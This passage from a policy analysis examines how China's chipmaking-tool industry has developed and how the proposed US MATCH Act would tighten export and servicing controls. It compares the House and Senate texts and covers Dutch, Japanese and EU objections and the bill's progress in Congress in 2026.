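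| Tool | Chinese position | Likely effect of a ban on new sales |
|---|---|---|
| Etching | 37% of home purchases in 2025, up from 10% in 2021 | Mostly moves sales to Chinese firms |
| Deposition | About 40% of the home market in 2025, but under 1% of world sales of atomic layer tools in 2024 | Moves many sales, but blocks some advanced steps |
| Measurement and inspection | Below 25% of the home market in early 2026 | Slows fabs until Chinese tools improve |
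| Immersion DUV lithography | Early testing and reported first production | Limits new advanced capacity |
| EUV lithography | Prototype | Already banned |

The last column is a judgement based on market figures, which do not directly measure the machines' quality. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* (2026) similarly concludes that Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the level needed for advanced chips, although they may process fewer wafers an hour and Chinese firms could not quickly build enough of them.

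Broad categories of equipment, such as deposition, can mislead. Chinese firms do well in physical vapour deposition, where Naura's share of world sales rose from 1% to 10% between 2019 and 2024. But China gained no share in atomic layer deposition, according to a July 2025 analysis by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). This technique, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time, is more important for the most advanced chips.

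Chinese companies held 10.2% of the world market for etching and cleaning tools in 2025, 9.8% for deposition tools and 0.2% for lithography tools, according to CSET's update, *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026). *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) found that nine of the ten listed Chinese toolmakers increased revenue by 13.9% to 49.1% in the first half of 2026, but their gross margins mostly did not rise with it.

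YMTC is a useful test of whether Chinese tools can replace American ones, because it has had no American tools since 2022. American Affairs reports that it has a fully domestic production line for advanced memory and may equip its third fab entirely with Chinese tools. But a later article, *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026), describes 70% domestic tools as a target and finds that YMTC still needs foreign tools for its advanced memory. Four years without American suppliers have evidently made YMTC rely much more on Chinese tools, but have not made it self-sufficient.

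China missed its 2015 target for immersion DUV lithography. In early 2026 SMIC was testing a machine from Yuliangsheng, a company half-owned by the Huawei-linked toolmaker SiCarrier. The machine was probably designed for 28 nm chips, although SMIC's experience with ASML machines suggests that the company would eventually try to use it for 7 nm. China Daily reported in July that a Chinese company had started production, but this does not show that the machines are accurate and reliable enough to replace ASML's. If they become good enough, a ban on immersion machines will lose much of its effect.

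China is further from making its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could generate EUV light. Printing working chips also requires extremely precise mirrors, clean masks, light-sensitive coatings and tight control of the whole machine. The leading tools for writing EUV masks come from IMS Nanofabrication, an Austrian company owned by Intel, and Japan's NuFlare. American Affairs describes an optimistic scenario in which Huawei's network makes small numbers of chips with EUV by 2027, while Reuters suggested production would not begin before 2030.

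### What has happened to advanced chip production

Without EUV, China's advanced chips have been more expensive and harder to make. The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%. Shivakumar and colleagues criticize the controls but agree that these have effectively kept China from going beyond 7 nm in the near term. By early 2026, no independent examination of a Chinese product had clearly confirmed that SMIC was making 5 nm chips on a commercial scale.

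China's capacity to make advanced chips is still growing. American Affairs estimates that SMIC has enough ASML machines to process about 70,000 advanced wafers a month, and that China's total could approach 100,000 by the end of 2026. A ban on new immersion machines would leave existing fabs in place.

Chinese fabs' output of AI chips is much harder to estimate. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year. The American Enterprise Institute cites reported shipments of 800,000, but Huawei built most of the chips it shipped from stockpiled wafers made by TSMC, so the larger figure is weak evidence of how many chips Chinese fabs could make.

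Huawei's 2026 target is 1.6 million dies, and an AI processor may contain more than one. If every processor used two, that would be enough for 800,000 processors, the same as reported shipments for 2025. But Chinese fabs would have to make many more of the dies as the TSMC stockpile ran out.

American Affairs cites an upper estimate by the analyst TP Huang of three million AI chips a year for all Chinese designers, based on 100,000 wafers with 30 good dies each. The same article says that SMIC reportedly gets fewer than ten good dies for Huawei's Ascend AI processors from a wafer that holds about 60. At six good dies per wafer, 100,000 wafers would yield only 600,000.

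The number of wafers is just as uncertain. If China reaches a capacity of 100,000 wafers a month, Huang's calculation would require only about one month's output, but SMIC also has to make phone processors and other chips. Estimates therefore depend heavily on how SMIC divides its capacity, and none of these figures is an audited count of production.

Finished AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, so a shortage of it could hold China's output below what SMIC's production of dies would allow. Huawei has been drawing on a stockpile of this memory from South Korean suppliers. CXMT is the only mainland company for which there is good evidence of a path to making significant quantities, mostly of older types.

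### Could fabs keep running without foreign servicing?

American companies already need a licence to service tools in advanced Chinese fabs, while ASML and Tokyo Electron can still do this work. Because China has several hundred immersion machines, ending that servicing could affect its output sooner than a ban on new sales would.

Supporters of a servicing ban point out that chipmaking tools need constant maintenance. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese fabs to calibrate tools, replace parts and prevent breakdowns, according to ChinaTalk. Some experts it cites think the tools would stop working within a year without this servicing. The Center for a New American Security more cautiously predicted significant degradation over the same period.

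ChinaTalk itself doubts that the fabs would suddenly stop. Most of the companies' field engineers are local Chinese hires, and many others work for Chinese subcontractors. If ASML left, fabs could hire them directly at higher pay. Some specialised repairs would be harder, because ASML may send engineers from the Netherlands for them.

Parts are a bigger problem. Immersion machines need new laser light sources when the old ones wear out, usually from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton. The MATCH Act does not make clear whether such suppliers could keep delivering if ASML could not service the machines. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might provide a replacement, and unauthorised suppliers already sell copies of many parts. Fabs could also strip some machines to repair others, which would gradually reduce output.

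YMTC has operated without American servicing since 2022, which shows that a large Chinese fab can survive the loss of some foreign support. This is less relevant to lithography, where American firms do not make the main machines. YMTC could turn to Naura and AMEC for etching and deposition, but SMIC has no established Chinese supplier to replace a failed ASML scanner. The case for a servicing ban is therefore strongest in lithography, though the ban's effect would depend on how well it covered parts. According to ChinaTalk, losing the ASML machines altogether could halt China's advanced chipmaking for some years.

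### Ordinary chips and retaliation

China now has about half of the world's capacity for mature chips, which are used in products such as cars, appliances and industrial equipment, according to Shivakumar and colleagues. A ban on new tools would mainly slow the building of new fabs and would be unlikely to cause immediate shortages. Ending servicing at existing mature-chip fabs could reduce supply much sooner, before companies elsewhere could build replacement capacity. Supporters of the widest controls see China's growing share as a reason to act, but a sudden interruption would hurt the same foreign buyers they want to protect.

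China has already responded to chip controls by restricting exports of materials. In July 2023, the month Japan updated its tool controls, Beijing announced restrictions on gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. China produces 90% of the world's gallium and 60% of its germanium, according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. In October 2023, the month the United States updated its own rules, China announced restrictions on graphite, which is used in electric car batteries. China responded quickly to the December 2024 controls, as the consultancy The Asia Group noted, by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

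Rare earths gave Beijing more leverage. In November 2025 the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in return for a pause in China's new rare-earth controls. Retaliation can therefore raise the cost of a US rule and also persuade Washington to suspend it.

ChinaTalk suggests that a law might provoke less retaliation than a presidential decision, because the president could tell Beijing that only Congress can change the law. But it accepts that China might ignore the distinction and restrict rare earths anyway. American Affairs expects Japan to be especially cautious, because it depends on Chinese rare earths and Beijing has recently tightened its licensing of exports to Japan.

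## Bringing the Netherlands and Japan into line

A Chinese fab that cannot buy an American tool can often buy a similar one from Japan, because Tokyo Electron competes with Lam and Applied Materials in etching and deposition. No American company supplies immersion lithography machines, which come from the Dutch company ASML and, in much smaller numbers, from Japan's Nikon. If the United States alone extended country-wide controls to node-agnostic tools, American companies would lose sales while Chinese fabs kept buying many of the same kinds of machine from U.S. allies.

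There is already a gap of this kind in sales to restricted firms. In 2024, firms that the House Select Committee on the CCP counts as restricted at the time of sale bought $786 million of goods and services from the three US toolmakers, $1.23 billion from Tokyo Electron and $2.98 billion from ASML. The two allied companies therefore made 84% of the five companies' sales to these firms. Many of these sales would have been legal for an American company too, since the committee also counts firms on lists that do not restrict exports. ASML's total does not show that it took business from American rivals, because it has a near-monopoly in lithography. Tokyo Electron's total is better evidence of lost American business, because the company sells the same kinds of tool as Lam and Applied.

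### What the Dutch and Japanese rules cover

The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. In September 2023 it began requiring licences for ASML's NXT:2000i and newer immersion machines. The next month the United States claimed control over two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, when they were bound for advanced fabs in China. The Dutch government added both models to its own list in September 2024, so ASML now applies to The Hague for those licences instead of Washington. In April 2025 the Dutch government added some measurement and inspection equipment.

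These rules apply to exports to any country outside the European Union (EU). Every sale of an NXT:1980i to China therefore already needs a Dutch licence, even if the buyer is a fab that makes only 28 nm chips. But Dutch officials judge applications case by case and do not refuse them all. The Dutch government could keep the machine out of China just by changing its licensing policy.

Japan has required export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, including tools for cleaning, deposition, lithography and etching. Exporters need an individual licence for most destinations, including China, but the process is simpler for 42 friendly countries and regions. The list focuses on tools for advanced chips, so it leaves out many tools that are used to make both advanced and older chips.

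American companies and their Dutch and Japanese competitors have similar freedom to supply tools that work for both older and advanced chips to a Chinese fab that makes older chips and is not on the US Entity List. The differences are larger when the buyer is on the list, because American companies may then need a licence even for a spare part, and neither the Netherlands nor Japan has a direct equivalent. The US also restricts parts for Chinese companies that build chipmaking tools, while Dutch and Japanese controls on parts are narrower.

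Servicing is the other main gap. Unlike the United States, both allies let their companies maintain tools in advanced Chinese fabs, even tools they would no longer allow to be sold, according to ChinaTalk.

### How the MATCH Act would work

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 2 April 2026 with cosponsors from both parties. Its original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), defines country-wide controls as a licence requirement with a policy of denial for any destination in a "country of concern". The countries of concern are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, plus any other arms-embargoed country that the secretary of state adds.

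Fabs that already exist when the bill becomes law would be exempt if a company based outside these countries owns and operates them. Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an could therefore keep receiving tools, but a new Samsung fab in China could not. The definition also includes servicing, so ASML could not repair an immersion machine at a Chinese-owned fab, even if the fab had never made anything more advanced than a 28 nm chip.

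The bill covers a tool or component if, on the date the bill becomes law, no country of concern makes one in high volume that is comparable to the world market leader's product. If a Chinese tool became competitive a year later, the foreign version would still be controlled.

Whatever the result of that test, the original House text covers all tools that already need a licence for the whole of China. It also names four groups:

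- all immersion DUV machines, whatever their overlay
- deposition and etching tools for through-silicon vias, the vertical connections in stacked memory
- cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures
- cobalt deposition tools, used for fine wiring in advanced chips

Naming every immersion machine would end the distinction that now leaves the NXT:1980i just outside the US country-wide control. The bill would also cover tools in three export categories by default, unless officials decide otherwise. These categories include 3B993 but not 3B994, although the House Select Committee on the CCP wanted to control both.

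A separate part of the bill would deny particular facilities servicing and every item that the United States can bring under its jurisdiction. These restrictions would cover Chinese-owned fabs that make advanced chips, and any facility that SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker owns or has ever owned. SMIC's older fabs would face the same restrictions as its 7 nm lines. The restrictions would also cover the companies' joint-venture and research partners.

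The Commerce and State Departments would have to start talks with allies immediately and meet these deadlines:

| Time after the bill becomes law | Required step |
|---|---|
| 60 days | Give Congress a list of covered tools and facilities |
| 90 days | Brief Congress on the talks and on incentives for allies |
| 150 days | Apply the controls to American tools, and either certify that all allied suppliers have matched them or name those that have not |

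For each country named at 150 days, the departments would have to apply the controls themselves, through the foreign direct product rule, by restricting the use of American components in foreign machines, or both. They could postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if they certified that the delay served national security and that allies were taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to adopt matching controls. The Defense and Energy Departments would have to agree.

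If an ally later adopted the full controls, the United States could lift its own controls on that country's exports. It would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its rules. The act would expire after five years.

### How the versions differ

Republican Pete Ricketts introduced the Senate version on 13 April, with cosponsors including the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. ChinaTalk considers the two bills identical in substance, but the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) differs in several ways that matter:

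| Provision | House bill as introduced | Senate bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese output needed to exempt a tool | "High volume", with no figure | Enough for 75% of demand in countries of concern |
| Chinese quality needed to exempt a tool | Comparable to the market leader's product | Good enough that advanced chipmakers elsewhere would not prefer the leader's tool |
| When US controls extend to an ally's tools | Officials have not certified that all allies match the controls | Officials certify that diplomacy with that ally has failed and delay would harm security |
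| What the 90-day waiver delays | Controls on American and allied tools | Certification about allies only |
| Expiry | Five years | None |

The most important difference between the House and Senate texts is the rule for extending controls to allies. Under the House text, US controls follow automatically if an ally misses the deadline. Under the Senate text, officials must first certify that they have exhausted diplomatic channels, which gives a reluctant administration more room to keep negotiating. The Senate bill also calls a diplomatic agreement with "positive incentives" the best route. Because of its waiver, however, American toolmakers would come under the new controls after 150 days, while their allied competitors could have another 90.

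The 75% test would be hard for Chinese toolmakers to meet. Even in etching and deposition, they had only about 40% of their home market in 2025. If officials applied the test to these broad categories, both would remain controlled, even though banning them would mostly shift sales to Chinese firms. Officials could reach a different conclusion about a particular type of etching machine. A company's current sales may also understate how many machines it could make.

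The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to BillTrack50's *HR8170*. The amendment dropped the blanket ban on cryogenic etching machines and reportedly narrowed the restrictions on immersion DUV machines.

*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported in July that senior senators would include the proposal in a package of amendments to the Senate's National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy bill that Congress passes each year. In December, the plan still gave allies 150 days to match US controls, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026).

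### The allied objections

Dutch ministers object mainly to the United States deciding what a Dutch company may sell. In June the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was in Washington for the cabinet's second set of talks there in a short period (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). In November the government called the US bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Later that month Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026).

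The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress, arguing that the restrictions could undermine the technological lead they were meant to protect (The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026)). On 4 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten said the cabinet would write too, and called the bill extremely unwise and unnecessary given existing rules and agreements (Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026)).

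Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cites Politico. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and offered to coordinate more closely as equals. He also said Europe's controls were effective and had "no leakage". That may be true of the goods European rules restrict, but the dispute is largely about sales and servicing that those rules allow.

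Europe also has a large commercial interest. China provides about 20% of ASML's sales, and the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf are key suppliers to ASML. Zeiss warned that the measures would place a disproportionate burden on European technology companies. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. The investment bank JP Morgan cut its forecast for ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, expecting Chinese demand for its less advanced tools to dry up if the restrictions took effect (Darroch (2026), in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*). That cut equals about half of China's present share of ASML's sales. Both figures are projections, and the actual loss would depend on how many of the machines ASML could sell elsewhere.

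Japan appears to have been much quieter in public than the Netherlands, although Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon would all have to comply. The ban on immersion machines would directly affect Nikon but not Canon, which does not make them. Tokyo Electron would probably lose the most, because it sells many tools used to make both older and advanced chips and services them in Chinese fabs. Tokyo's silence does not mean it supports the bill, and its dependence on Chinese rare earths gives it a reason for caution.

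### Would compulsion work?

The bill's supporters argue that negotiation has gone on long enough. Talks with the Netherlands and Japan have continued since at least the Biden administration without closing the servicing gap. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), Baumgartner says the bill would make sure the United States and its allies "move in lockstep". In an April 2026 report, the House Select Committee on the CCP also recommended passing the bill, according to its press release, *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*.

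The earlier agreements stopped EUV sales to China and then ended Chinese orders for ASML's best immersion machines. They also show that both allies have the legal power to act, and roughly how long they need. Japan's 2023 controls took effect 114 days after they were announced, and the Netherlands' took effect after 177. A 150-day deadline is therefore realistic for a government that has already decided to act, but it leaves little time to persuade one that has not.

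American pressure has also changed Dutch rules before. The Netherlands began requiring export licenses for the NXT:1980i less than a year after the United States claimed control over some sales of it. But the Dutch government then decided for itself who could buy the machine. Doing the same again would not satisfy the MATCH Act, which requires that licenses be refused.

The US sanctions on a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982 show how compulsion can fail. In June that year the Reagan administration extended its ban on equipment for the pipeline to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and to foreign companies using American technology under licence. European governments ordered companies to carry on with their contracts. A Dutch court rejected the US claim to jurisdiction and ordered Sensor Nederland, the subsidiary of an American company, to deliver equipment bound for the Soviet Union.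 Reagan lifted the sanctions in November.

ChinaTalk considers the MATCH Act different from the pipeline case because the Act follows years of talks and gives allies time to respond. The Netherlands and Japan have also tacitly accepted the foreign direct product rule as a way to stop smuggling through other countries. European governments saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security, whereas ChinaTalk sees tool sales to China as a matter of particular companies' revenue. The Dutch government would dispute that last point, since ASML is the country's largest company and ministers call the issue one of sovereignty.

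The United States also has more practical leverage over ASML than it had over the pipeline's builders. ASML's immersion machines use light sources from its San Diego subsidiary, Cymer. The bill would let Washington restrict such components even if a Dutch court rejected its claim over the finished machine.

The EU could respond with its blocking statute, a 1996 law that forbids European companies to comply with foreign laws on an official list. But when the EU used it against renewed US sanctions on Iran in 2018, many large European companies left Iran anyway to protect their American business. ASML would probably make a similar choice.

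Washington would find it harder to punish ASML for refusing. The threat of cutting the company off from American technology is strong enough to deter new sales, but carrying it out in full would disrupt the supply of EUV machines to chipmakers everywhere, including Intel. Enforcing a servicing ban would be harder still, since ASML and Tokyo Electron employ many of their engineers in China. Washington would need Dutch and Japanese officials to share information and investigate breaches, and they would have less reason to help if it had imposed the rules against their will.

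### Where the bill stands

The MATCH Act was not law as of 7 December 2026, and the House had not voted on it as a separate bill since the committee approved it in April. On 22 July the House passed its version of the NDAA by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate's version was still stalled, according to the news site MeriTalk. By late August the Senate's version included the MATCH Act, and American Compass and two other conservative groups urged House leaders to keep it and two other chip bills in the final law.

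*Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that the White House opposed all three measures. A senior European official said that when European officials complained about the MATCH Act, the White House told them only that the bill was Congress's initiative. If the bill passes, the same administration will have to write and enforce the regulations.

Supporters want to pass the MATCH Act as part of the final NDAA before the year-end recess. Darroch reported that Congress was due to vote later in December, while Republicans still held majorities in both houses. Sjoerdsma cut short a visit to Qatar to spend two days in Washington that week asking for changes. In June, the Netherlands had joined Pax Silica, a US-led group on chip and AI supply chains, partly hoping to convince Congress that more restrictions on ASML were unnecessary.
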